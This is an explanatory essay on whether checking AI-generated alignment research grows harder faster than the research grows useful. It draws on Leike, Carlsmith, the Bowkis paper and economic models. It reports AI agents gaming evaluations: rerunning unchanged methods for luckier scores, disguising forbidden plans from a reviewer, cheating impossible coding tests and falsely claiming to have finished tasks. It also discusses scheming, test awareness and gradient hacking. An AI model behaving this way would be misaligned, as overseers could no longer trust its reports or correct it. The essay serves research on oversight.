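# Whether checking AI research gets harder faster than the research gets more useful

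## What it means to check AI-made alignment research

Some AI developers plan to have AI systems do much of the research meant to make later AI systems safe, while people check the results. As the systems improve, their research becomes more useful, but their mistakes may also become harder to find. Whether the plan can work depends largely on which grows faster, the usefulness of the research or the difficulty of checking it.

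Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and to find out whether they do. Some of it looks like ordinary machine learning engineering, such as training a model in a new way and measuring whether it lies less often. Other parts depend on judgement, like deciding which experiments we could learn from about a system that nobody has built yet.

### The plan to automate it

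Jan Leike worked on OpenAI's alignment team in 2022 and now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike argued that people need not solve the whole alignment problem themselves. They need one system that is aligned well enough for the narrow job of alignment research and "capable enough to make more alignment progress than we can". People would then evaluate research instead of producing it, and would discard whatever they could not rigorously evaluate. Leike was optimistic partly because judging research tends to be easier than doing it.

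In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts alignment research as safely automated when AI labour safely performs every cognitive task in it at least as well as top human experts. Carlsmith distinguishes this from a full hand-over, in which people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring the quality of the work. People still play that part under Leike's plan.

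*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, sketches how this would run over several generations of AI. Human researchers and the current AI agents study how to align the next, somewhat stronger agent. They combine all their evidence into an overall safety assessment, a probability that the next agent is safe to use. If the assessment is good enough, the developer puts the new agent to work, including on research into its own successor, so an uncorrected mistake in one round can affect the next.

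In an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike divided the work into running machine learning experiments and the larger job of deciding which experiments to run. Agents are much further along at running experiments than at choosing them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two trials in which agents took on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors graded the outcome. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on the questions and had both papers rejected. Two trials are a small sample, but they show that working code and a complete manuscript are poor evidence of a good answer, so somebody has to check the answer itself.

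The generator is the system that produces a piece of work. The checker judges that work, and can be a person, an AI, or a person with AI help. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system, for instance by having AIs criticise each other's work. An undetected error is a mistake in work that has passed its check. The checking burden is the expert time, compute and delay needed to make the chance of an undetected error acceptably low.

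### Four checks on one result

Suppose a team of AI agents submits a paper on a training method that rewards a language model for giving the same answer whether or not the user pushes for a convenient falsehood. When the agents test the method on 1,000 questions, the share of answers that contradict what the model says without pressure falls from 30% to 10%. They conclude that the method reduces deception. A human researcher has to decide whether to use it on the company's next model.

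The researcher might first check whether the code implements the method in the paper. The scoring script might drop every question that the trained model declines to answer, and the agents might have left this out of the write-up. The 10% would then describe a smaller and easier set of questions. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real mismatches between papers and code, taken from reproduction reports and from issues that users filed on GitHub. In one, the paper describes scaling and shifting a network's internal values by two learned quantities, but the code first squeezes both quantities to between 0 and 1, so the network can only shrink values and push them upwards. The paper and code contain everything a checker needs to spot such a mismatch, yet the best of 22 language models found only 46.7% of them. This is that model's detection rate, the share of wrong outputs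 that a checker rejects, counted per mismatch.

The models had particular trouble with long inputs and with details missing from the paper, so a short program should be easier to check. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used such a check in a real project similar to the invented example. Their agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, searched for training methods that reduce deception and nine other failures in small models. Before each training run, a monitor compared the agent's write-up with its code and rejected the method if the two differed materially.

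Even if the code does match, the result may not replicate. Training involves random choices, and an agent that tries twenty random seeds (the numbers that fix those choices) and reports only the best result is reporting luck as progress. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of the 39 were reruns of an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Catching this requires running the experiment again, which takes computing time. The checker often has to reconstruct parts of the research too, because, as *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) notes about replication in general, a paper preserves only part of the research that led to it.

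In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents could reproduce 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Where the code, data and trained model were all available, the best agent reproduced 41% of the papers. The best rate was 27% where agents had to train the model themselves, and 15% where they had to write the code. Three of the four agents ran on open-weight models, which trail the strongest systems, and failed attempts used on average only 29% of their computing budget, so many of these failures reflect the agents' shortcomings. People also fail to reproduce many papers. One long human effort, cited in the paper, reproduced 162 of 255 papers without the original code. A failed replication always leaves some doubt about whether the result was wrong or the attempt was poor.

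Now suppose that five fresh runs all land near 10%. The number is sound, and the researcher still does not know whether it measures deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define the worrying kind as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to accomplish something. The three authors, all at Google DeepMind, point out that a false answer can have other sources:

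- The model may have learned a reflex, as when researchers train it to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice.
- It may be playing a part set out in the prompt.
- Its beliefs may have shifted with the prompt, in which case the false answer is an honest one.

If most of the 1,000 questions asked the model to play a role, such as a salesman with a faulty car, the new training may have taught it little more than to drop the role. This worry applies to tests that researchers use. Chen and colleagues name MASK as a public benchmark for deception, and Smith and colleagues take one of their examples of ambiguous role-play from it.

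OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal), met a version of this problem when they trained models not to take covert actions, meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of relevant information. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the o3 model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across tests that differed from the training. On conversations resembling real use, which OpenAI scored with a different method, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. The trained models also recognised more often that they were in a test, and when the researchers removed that recognition from the models' written reasoning, covert actions increased. Apollo Research accepts that awareness of testing could explain part of the improvement. Rerunning the tests would not settle this, because it would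 produce the same numbers and no evidence about the model's aims. The lack of such evidence is why *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a survey of deception benchmarks, treats strategic deception as fundamentally harder to measure than false output.

The remaining check, and the one that matters most to the company, is whether the finding carries over to a stronger system. Chen and colleagues' best deception method, which the agents had found on a model of about 2 billion parameters, still worked when they tried it on a model 4.5 times the size.

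An earlier experiment had less luck. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looking for better ways to train a strong model using only a weak model as teacher. On a scale where 0 means no better than the teacher and 1 means as good as training on correct answers, two human researchers had reached 0.23 and the agents reached 0.97. Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, with its production training systems. The gain was half a point, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, put within the noise. They suspect their own application of the method, and they tried only one, so this is weak evidence about how often such findings transfer. (The two accounts do not even agree on which method it was. In Anthropic's summary it is the agents' most effective one; in the technical account it is one that had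 scored 0.78.)

In both experiments the researchers had access to the larger model, but the system that matters most may not exist yet. Even once it does, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can safely put it in a position to do serious harm just to see how it behaves. Researchers have to infer its behaviour from smaller models and staged tests.

The checks get harder as they move from a paper's code to whether its results carry over to stronger systems. Comparing the code with the paper takes careful reading. Replication takes more work, but it produces a number. Deciding whether a score captures deception requires a judgement about a model's aims, on which experts can disagree. A forecast about a stronger system requires the same judgement, plus evidence that nobody can collect yet. Researchers describe this as a spectrum from crisp tasks, which have clear criteria that experts agree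 on, to fuzzy tasks, which require judgement and on which experts may differ.

This order is rough. When all the working code is released, rerunning an experiment can be quicker than reading it, and Salunkhe and colleagues note that recent models have nearly saturated a benchmark of exactly that task. The percentages above don't rank the checks either, because they come from quite different tests.

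Even a result that passes all four checks is only one part of an overall safety assessment. If ten papers rely on the same doubtful test of deception, they tend to be wrong together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### The useful-but-safe band

The plan needs a useful-but-safe band, a range of capability at which AI greatly speeds up alignment research but does not yet pose a catastrophic danger. This applies to alignment research the idea of a "sweet spot" from Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025), where AI systems could radically improve safety work but could not disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. Carlsmith is unsure that such a zone will exist or last. How long developers spend in it also depends on the pace of AI progress.

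Checking affects both edges of the band. If a result takes as long to check as it would have taken to produce by hand, the system saves no time, however capable it is. Slow checking therefore raises the lower edge. The upper edge depends on countermeasures, which come partly from alignment research. An undetected error in that research can lower the upper edge or mislead the developer about where it is.

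### Three claims about checking

People who say that checking will not keep up may mean any of three things.

They may mean that checking gets harder in absolute terms, so that a result from a stronger system takes more expert hours to check. This is plausible, but it isn't a problem on its own. If checking a result goes from 10 hours to 30, while the human work the result replaces goes from 40 hours to 400, the researcher saves 370 hours instead of 30.

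People who say that checking AI research is getting harder may mean that it gets harder relative to the value of the work. Suppose checking time rises from 10 hours to 45, while the work the AI replaces rises only from 40 hours to 50. The time saved falls from 30 hours to 5, and another step like that would eliminate it.

Or they may mean that undetected errors become more frequent or more harmful, which can happen even if checking takes no more hours. Suppose 10 of every 100 results are wrong and the checker rejects 8 of those, so 2 get through. A better generator makes only 5 errors, but they are subtler, so the checker rejects 2 and lets 3 through. The accepted work is now less reliable even though the generator makes fewer errors. The harm can also grow while the number of undetected errors stays the same. Carlsmith observes that a bad result in AI capabilities research typically leads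 to a failed training run, after which the team tries again, whereas a critical flaw in the case for a system's safety may leave no chance to try again.

The band would narrow only if checking took more effort relative to the value of the research, or if undetected errors got worse. The two are linked, because a developer in a hurry can always check less and let more errors through. But an increase in the hours that checking takes does not by itself show that the plan is in trouble.

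None of this requires a system that intends to deceive. The incomplete scoring script and the badly chosen questions in the invented paper could both come from an agent with no hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues set deliberate sabotage aside and argue that systematic mistakes alone could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment. Carlsmith lists other failures that don't require scheming, including work that plays to reviewers' biases and work that reviewers don't know how to judge. Some cases fall in between. In Chen and colleagues' study, eight of the 39 flagged methods involved an attempt to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. These attempts were deliberate, but isolated cheating of this kind falls short of scheming as Bowkis and colleagues define it.

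Scheming would raise the standard for checks. Carlsmith compares it to reviewing an employee's code, where a process that catches innocent bugs may still miss the ones the employee is trying to hide. Most of the evidence on checking concerns honest error. For example, the 46.7% figure for mismatches between papers and code measures how checkers do when, as far as anyone knows, nobody is hiding anything.

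## A simple model of usefulness against checking cost

The examples above count hours and undetected errors separately. A small model can put both on one scale and show when a better generator leaves a researcher worse off. Its numbers are invented, so it can show which quantities matter but not how large they are in real research.

### The formula

Suppose a generator produces an output, such as a paper, that is right with probability p. A checker accepts right work with probability s and rejects wrong work with probability t, so t is the detection rate. The output is right and passes the check with probability ps. It is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)(1 − t). The share of accepted work that is wrong is therefore:

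(1 − p)(1 − t) / [(1 − p)(1 − t) + ps]

To see whether the work is worth having, let V be the value of a right result, L the loss from an undetected error, and K the cost of one check. The net value per output is:

psV − (1 − p)(1 − t)L − K

We could measure both usefulness and checking in days of a researcher's time. Rejected work adds no usefulness, even if it was right, but checking it still takes time.

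| Case | p | s | t | Share of accepted work that is wrong | V | L | K | Net value per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak generator, ordinary tasks | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 25% | 10 | 20 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Strong generator, ordinary tasks | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 9% | 10 | 20 | 1 | 5.95 |
| Strong generator, harder tasks | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 46% | 30 | 60 | 4 | −13.75 |
| Strong generator, harder tasks, assisted checking | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 24% | 30 | 60 | 4 | 1.25 |

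The weak generator is right half the time, and its mistakes are obvious enough for the checker to reject 70% of them. About a quarter of the accepted work is still wrong, and the output is barely worth the effort of checking it.

The strong generator gets 90% of the same tasks right. Its mistakes are much subtler, so the checker rejects only 20% of them. The accepted work still improves, and the net value rises to 5.95.

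Then the researcher gives the strong generator harder tasks, which it gets right only half the time. These tasks are worth three times as much, an undetected error does three times the damage, and each check takes four times as much effort. Nearly half the accepted work is now wrong, and the researcher would be better off without the AI. Even with the ordinary values of V, L and K, the net value would be −4.25, and the higher values reduce it further.

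In the last row, better tools or an AI assistant brings the detection rate back to 70% at the same cost per check. This makes the harder tasks worth doing again, but only barely. If the assistance raised the cost per check from 4 to 6, the net value would be negative.

### What the result depends on

Subtler errors alone did not make the accepted work worse. In 100 ordinary tasks, the weak generator leaves 15 undetected errors and the strong one leaves 8. The strong generator makes only 10 errors in total, so it would leave fewer than the weak one even if the checker caught none of them.

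Something similar happens with short programming problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that a larger share of stronger models' wrong programs pass a fixed set of tests. But *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that a program that passes the tests is less likely to be wrong if it came from a stronger model. These findings are compatible, and Iyengar's draws on the earlier paper's data.

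The damage in the example comes from moving to tasks where the generator is often wrong and the checker often can't tell. If the checker detects 20% of errors, the strong generator has to be right about 72% of the time to match the weak generator's error share of 25%.

Running the generator again doesn't solve this. Iyengar considers a researcher who generates many candidate answers and submits one that passes. The chance of submitting a right answer rises with the number of candidates, but levels off at the share of passing answers that are right. For the strong generator on harder tasks, that limit is 54%.

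The ratio of L to V also matters. On ordinary tasks, the strong generator is worth using until L, the loss from an undetected error, reaches about nine times V, the value of a right result. In alignment research, L could exceed that threshold if the error is in the case for deploying a dangerous system.

Stroebl and colleagues tested the effect of this ratio on real programs. They let models retry each problem until a program passed a limited set of tests, then added 1 for a correct program and subtracted between 0 and 8 for a wrong one that passed. The best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even when they ignored computing time. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the value of a correct one, the best number of attempts for some weak models was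 zero.

In the table, t is fixed, but t also depends on how much effort the checker makes. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (2026), Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi model a worker who decides whether to delegate a task to AI and how much effort to put into checking the output. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns. The benefit of that effort is proportional to the chance that the AI is wrong, so a more accurate AI gives the worker less reason to check.

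In the example, too, raising the detection rate from 20% to 70% is worth only 1 unit per output on ordinary tasks, because the strong generator makes few mistakes there, but 15 units on harder tasks. A researcher who has learned to check the strong generator lightly on ordinary tasks is sensible, but would lose a great deal by keeping the habit on harder ones.

Huang and colleagues add that the worker may not bear the whole loss from a failure. In their worked example, a failure causes a loss of 6 for the worker and 12 for the institution, so the worker may check less than the institution would like. They show that better AI can then make some workers' output less valuable to the institution, even though every worker acts rationally.

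K isn't fixed either, because reviewers have other work waiting. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a workflow in which each minute spent on one AI output delays everything behind it. In the model, reviewers check fewer outputs as the queue grows, and more when an undetected error would do more harm or when review is more effective. A generator that produces ten times as many papers could therefore lower the detection rate even if the errors are no harder to see.

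### Staying with checkable work

The formula does not require the researcher to take on harder tasks. Using the strong generator only on ordinary tasks yields 5.95 per output, however badly the generator would do on other tasks. Harder tasks yield 1.25 per output even with assisted checking, and the checker would have to catch about 86% of errors on them for them to match ordinary tasks. So usefulness need not fall as systems improve, provided the researcher can tell which tasks are checkable and is free to choose them.

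*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) makes a more general version of this argument. It compares an AI's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, with the AI's answers sagging in between. Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres, and a user can safely cross only spans shorter than 6 metres. Although the average span is 5 metres, the user spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres over the walk, and they should stay off the bridge. A user who can see the pylons can use only the short spans, and so gains from a tool that would be too risky to use blind.

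Pass rates alone don't show how many errors the checker misses. In the example, the checker accepts about 94% of the strong generator's output on ordinary tasks and about 88% on harder ones. Judged by those rates, the harder work looks only slightly worse, but its share of wrong results is five times as high. The weak generator's pass rate is only 60%, even though its accepted work is much better than the strong generator's accepted work on harder tasks. A high pass rate can mean that the work is good or that the checker is missing errors, and telling these apart requires an independent way of finding out which results were right.

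Researchers can get that information by planting known errors or working on old problems whose answers they already have, but this takes time. Gans shows that learning where an AI is reliable is slow when tasks vary in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. The information also goes out of date, and Iyengar recommends remeasuring a checker's error rates whenever the generator changes. A developer that releases a new system every few months may have to repeat much of this work each time.

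The escape also fails if the developer needs an answer that is hard to check, such as how a stronger system will behave. A researcher can work on that question without AI, but then the human work limits overall progress, and the AI's speed on everything else helps much less. If the developer won't wait for the researcher, somebody will use the AI's answer anyway.

The comparison of 5.95 with 1.25 could also mislead here because it assumes that ordinary results are always worth 10 each. Once researchers have enough of them, another one may add very little to what they know about the next system, and the harder question may be the only one left worth answering.

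### The economic version

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a similar argument about the whole economy. They expect AI to make work cheap to produce much faster than people can make it cheap to check. Each task in their model has two costs:

Cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

Cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

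Complexity here means roughly how much someone would have to measure to solve the task. Available knowledge includes both public science and a firm's private data. The feedback delay is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was right. It might be milliseconds for a programming error that stops the code from running and years for an investment in a start-up. Catalini and colleagues count the whole delay as part of the checking cost, even if reading the work took an afternoon, because whoever approves the work remains responsible for it until the outcome is known. Experience lowers the checking cost because an expert can often predict the outcome without waiting for it.

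Under this formula, a forecast about a stronger system is far harder to check than whether a paper matches its code, even if both checks take the same number of hours, because the forecast may stay unsettled until the system exists.

Hiring more experienced checkers doesn't always make verification cheaper, because wages may rise faster with experience than speed does. If speed grew in proportion to experience and wages grew with its square, an expert with twice the experience would take half the time at four times the hourly rate, so the check would cost twice as much.

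In this model, a task is worth automating when automating it costs less than the human wage. It is affordable to verify when verifying it costs less than the verification budget, which is the most anyone will pay for the check. The measurability gap is the share of tasks worth automating minus the share that are affordable to verify.

This gap can understate the problem. Suppose that 60% of tasks are worth automating and 50% are affordable to verify, but only 30% are both. The gap is 10 percentage points, but another 30% of all tasks would be cheap for AI to do and too expensive for anyone to check. Catalini and colleagues therefore treat those unchecked tasks as the real source of risk and use the gap as a rough gauge of it.

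In the model, the gap between the cost to automate a task and the cost to verify the result should widen from both sides. More computing power and knowledge keep lowering the cost to automate, until nearly every task is worth automating. The supply of experienced checkers may also shrink, because people become experts partly by doing routine work that AI is taking over. In the simplest version of the model, experience settles at a level proportional to how much people practice. Halving the practice would eventually halve the experience and, at a constant wage, double the cost to verify. Experts also speed up automation when they check AI output, because their corrections become training data.

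*Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article by Murray, reports that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by around 16%, one of the figures behind this worry. This is only indirect evidence about alignment research, a small field whose future checkers may train quite differently.

People may still use work that is expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues argue that a firm may gain from using unchecked output if other people bear much of the loss when it fails. The same happens in the earlier illustration if the strong generator works on harder tasks without assisted checking and the developer bears only 20 of the 60 units of loss from an undetected error. The developer then gains 2.25 per output, while the developer and everyone else together lose 13.75. Firms would have a reason to spend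 more on checking if they were legally liable for such losses or had to insure against them.

### AI as the checker

AI could also do the checking. Catalini and colleagues include this option: as computing power grows, the cost of an AI check falls until it is lower than a human expert's. They warn that this creates false confidence, because a generator and a checker with similar designs and training data may miss the same mistakes. Verification then looks cheap and complete while the systems become less reliable. Their formula for how quickly systems drift from what people intend includes a penalty for such correlated errors, and they assume this penalty is much larger than 1.

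A low checking cost isn't enough by itself. If checking the strong generator's harder work cost nothing but still caught only 20% of errors, each output would result in a net loss of 9.75.

The benefit of adding AI checkers seems to depend on the task. Iyengar analysed eight language models that had judged answers from Llama-3.1-70B, an older open-weight model. On a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges, and taking a majority of nine judgements instead of a single one made wrong answers slightly more likely to pass. On hard science questions, the same change made wrong answers a quarter less likely to pass. So checkers do share blind spots, but it is an assumption that the penalty is much larger than 1 for every kind of work.

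The prediction that the gap will widen depends heavily on that assumption. If AI checkers made mostly independent mistakes, the growth in computing power that makes work cheap to produce would also make it cheap to check, and Catalini and colleagues would have much less reason to expect verification to fall behind.

They name three forces that could counter the gap:

- Observability means tools that turn an AI system's complicated behaviour into signals that an expert can interpret quickly. In the illustration, this raises the detection rate or lowers K.
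- Accelerated mastery uses AI-generated practice to train human checkers faster, replacing some of the experience that they would once have gained from routine work.
- Graceful degradation means designing systems to fall back on cautious behaviour when nobody can verify what they are doing. This leaves the gap where it is and reduces the harm that it causes.

Graceful degradation reduces L, the loss from an undetected error. With a detection rate of only 20%, the strong generator's harder work would break even if L were about 26 instead of 60. An AI developer might try this by limiting what a new system may do until the research behind its safety assessment has held up for a while. The limits would make the system less useful, and they help only if the developer notices the error before removing them.

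Catalini and colleagues derive their predictions from cost curves whose shapes they chose, and have not fitted the model to data. The model shows how a shortage of verification could develop if automation gets cheaper with computing power while reliable checking stays limited by human experience. It cannot show whether alignment research meets those conditions, or how soon a shortage would appear.

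*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) applies their argument to peer review, also in theory, and finds that it depends on what a journal's editor can see. In this model, researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only its scope. As long as ambitious papers take a lot of work to produce, weak researchers seldom attempt them, so the editor can infer something about quality from scope. AI makes papers easier to produce, which makes scope a weaker sign of quality. The editor then has to demand still broader papers to tell researchers apart, and those take more of the reviewers' time. Past a certain point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall. Reviewers who expect their time to contribute less then offer less of it, which can deepen the fall.

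When the editor can observe quality directly, the same fall in production costs never reduces verified knowledge or the reviewers' time, and may increase both. In Achim's model, then, falling production costs create a bottleneck only when the quality of research is hard to see in advance.

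## The case that checking falls behind

In a May 2026 paper, Bowkis and colleagues argue in detail that checking will fall behind even if the AI agents aren't scheming. They say the quality of much alignment research is hard to predict, and that people often can't judge it reliably even afterwards.

The plan could also fail because nobody finds a way to align the next agent, but then the developer knows this and can hold the agent back. If errors in the research go undetected, the developer deploys a misaligned agent while confident that it is safe.

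### Tasks that people judge badly

The research has to end in an overall safety assessment that shows a low risk and is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things happen. For example, about 2% of the agents assigned a 2% chance of scheming should turn out to be schemers. If the next agent will also do alignment research, the assessment has to estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to repeat the process.

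Producing such an assessment involves what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, meaning those on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Many other fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, nobody can define exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses reliably, so a developer can train an AI on their answers. Random mistakes would not matter much, because they tend to cancel out when several people judge the same thing. But if people tend to make the same mistake, adding judges makes everyone more confident in the wrong answer.

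One of these tasks is deciding what to conclude about alignment from a result, whether it comes from an honesty test or from signals inside the network. Another is combining many uncertain results into one probability. Bowkis and colleagues add steering a whole body of research, which includes noticing what nobody has studied.

Agents given only crisp tasks still have to make such judgements. An agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a situation that might bring them out, and interpret what the model does. Each choice is small, but together they affect whether the experiment is valid. In the early stages, people would still make most of the important judgements. Later, agents would invent metrics and lines of research and draft the safety assessments, while people acted more like a funding body reading reports on its grants.

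Human scientists have often judged such questions badly. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physicists could correct this mistake because they could test their hypotheses. Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of correction works less well in psychology, where testing is harder, and they expect alignment research to have even more trouble.

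### Why an AI's errors may be harder to find

If human research has these problems too, checking would fall behind only because of some further defect in AI research. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect one.

The first reason is optimisation pressure. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which teaches them to avoid the errors people notice, so the errors that remain are mostly ones people miss.

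As in the simple model, subtler errors don't by themselves make the accepted work worse. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 1,000 results, and reviewers would catch 80 of them. Training then removes 90% of the errors that reviewers catch and none of the ones they miss. Reviewers now catch 8 of the remaining 28 errors, so the detection rate falls from 80% to 29%, but 20 errors get through, the same number as before. More would get through only if training turned some of the errors that reviewers catch into ones they miss. If that happened to 10 of the original 80, 30 would get through. This could happen on hard-to-supervise tasks, where an agent can win approval by being convincing without being right.

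Second, agents may make mistakes unlike those people make. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer could learn to look for that. But language models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so an agent might give a test away through some feature of its writing that no reviewer would think to check.

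AI-made research may also be more correlated than human research. Copies of one agent share their weights and training data, so they are likely to share blind spots. Separate human research groups share assumptions as well, but usually not to this extent.

Agents can also produce far more papers than people can, so there are more errors in total and reviewers have less time for each paper. A safety assessment that draws on thousands of papers has many more possible connections between them, and a reviewer may not notice that two apparently separate results depend on the same thing.

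Finally, people may be unable to follow some arguments at all. If a system is far more capable than people, a method for aligning it might rely on concepts that people don't have, or on patterns an AI has picked up from enormous amounts of data. More time checking such an argument would not help much. The developer would have to reject it and lose its value, or accept it on trust.

These problems could compound. Humans designed the metric on which Anthropic's agents scored their weak-to-strong training methods. If agents start designing metrics too, a subtle flaw in one metric will affect every project that optimizes for it.

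Bowkis and colleagues support this part of the case with figures from developers. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed such tasks in 29% of samples. So agents often misbehave when a task is too hard for them. But this is little evidence that reviewers would miss the misbehavior, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Experiments comparing how many errors reviewers catch in weaker and stronger models' work would be better evidence.

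The paper also predicts that tasks will get harder to supervise as agents improve. More capable agents can design more elaborate experiments, which take more effort to evaluate. They could also misbehave in more ways, so researchers would have more to test for. For example, a model could manipulate its own training, which is called gradient hacking, and this might be harder to detect than the misbehaviour of current models.

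*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that something like this is already visible at Anthropic. The essay claims that as Anthropic's models advance, the company's own reports justify less and less confidence that the models are aligned. That is a bad sign for the plan, but it doesn't by itself show that checking is getting harder. Confidence could also fall because newer models behave worse, or because their misbehavior could do more damage.

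### Ten studies that share an assumption

A safety assessment can fail because of how it combines evidence, even when every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that offer evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how language models work, for example that a model's behaviour comes from a character it learned to play during training.

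An invented example shows how much a shared assumption like this matters. Suppose that, before any studies, the chance that a model is scheming is 20%. A safe model passes every study, and a scheming model passes each one a third of the time.

The odds of scheming start at 1 to 4. If the studies are independent, each pass divides the odds by 3, so ten passes divide them by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 236,000.

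Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption behind all the studies is false, in which case a scheming model passes every one of them. The chance that a schemer passes all ten is then:

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1

The ten passes together divide the odds by only about 10, to 1 to 40, which leaves a 2.4% chance of scheming.

| Studies passed | Chance of scheming, independent studies | Chance of scheming, 10% chance of a shared flaw |
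|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 1 in 236,000 | 2.4% |
| 20 | 1 in 14 billion | 2.4% |

The columns are still fairly close after two studies. After ten, someone who wrongly treats the studies as independent underestimates the risk by a factor of nearly 6,000. Each further study of the same kind makes the error larger, because it lowers the estimate but hardly changes the real risk. A large volume of AI-made research could therefore be dangerous even if its quality were high.

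An eleventh study that did not depend on the shared assumption would help much more. If a schemer again had a one-in-three chance of passing, a pass would lower the risk from 2.4% to 0.8%. Testing the assumption directly would help too. But researchers can do either only if they know which assumption the studies share.

Some connections are easy to find, as when two papers use the same technique for reading a network's internal signals. Others are hidden, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be connected even if no two of them are. For example, if you toss two coins, you can record how the first landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Knowing one of these facts doesn't help you guess either of the others, but knowing any two gives you the third.

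Connections can also change suddenly. Many papers might reasonably assume that the agent can't manipulate its own training. If the next agent learns to, all their conclusions become unreliable at once. Finance had a similar problem before 2008, when analysts estimated how likely mortgages were to default together using data from a period when house prices had only risen.

A developer could try to simplify the assessment by basing it on a few key papers. But if there is a lot of research, an agent would probably have to choose those papers, and people would then be trusting its judgement about which evidence matters.

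### Why trial and error may not correct the mistakes

Most fields make progress despite many errors that go undetected at first, because later work exposes them. In AI capabilities research, a bad idea usually scores badly on a benchmark.

In alignment research, the equivalent of the score is whether a model behaves badly once deployed, and finding out that way could be catastrophic. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that alignment has to work on the first attempt with a system intelligent enough to be really dangerous, because a failure would kill everyone, leaving no chance to try again.

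Researchers can still learn by trial and error from weaker systems. Current models often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning or behave in obviously deceptive ways, so people can tell fairly well whether a method has worked. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that what works on these models will keep working on models more capable than people, where the outcome is harder to judge.

Learning from a failure can be difficult even with weaker systems. If a developer sees signs of scheming and trains the model until they disappear, the developer may not know whether the training removed the scheming or only the signs. The developer can reduce this problem by keeping some tests out of training and using them only to choose between training methods. This makes the model less likely to learn to pass those tests while still scheming, but if the developer tries enough methods, one may produce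 a model that passes by luck.

### Buyers and judges who can't tell

Alignment researcher John Wentworth reached a similar conclusion earlier, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), by considering everyday goods. Wentworth expects that careful research into almost any household object, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, would turn up flaws that make life worse and that would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't notice these flaws or don't know that they matter, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

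Someone whose screen is at a bad height adjusts without thinking, gets a sore neck hours later, and may never connect the two. Wentworth expects a similar problem when people delegate alignment research to AI. Because they don't fully understand what they want or what to look for, they will miss flaws that turn out to be important. Wentworth still thinks this kind of delegation has a real chance of success, but doesn't expect it to work in most cases.

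The post presents this as Wentworth's main disagreement with Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, whom he takes to believe that checking is generally easy. One commenter replied that Christiano doesn't believe this. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments that the usual claim is only that checking is easier than producing. To Shah, unnoticed flaws in a refrigerator don't matter much unless building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Another commenter made the same point with a water bottle, which most people can check for leaks but very few could make.

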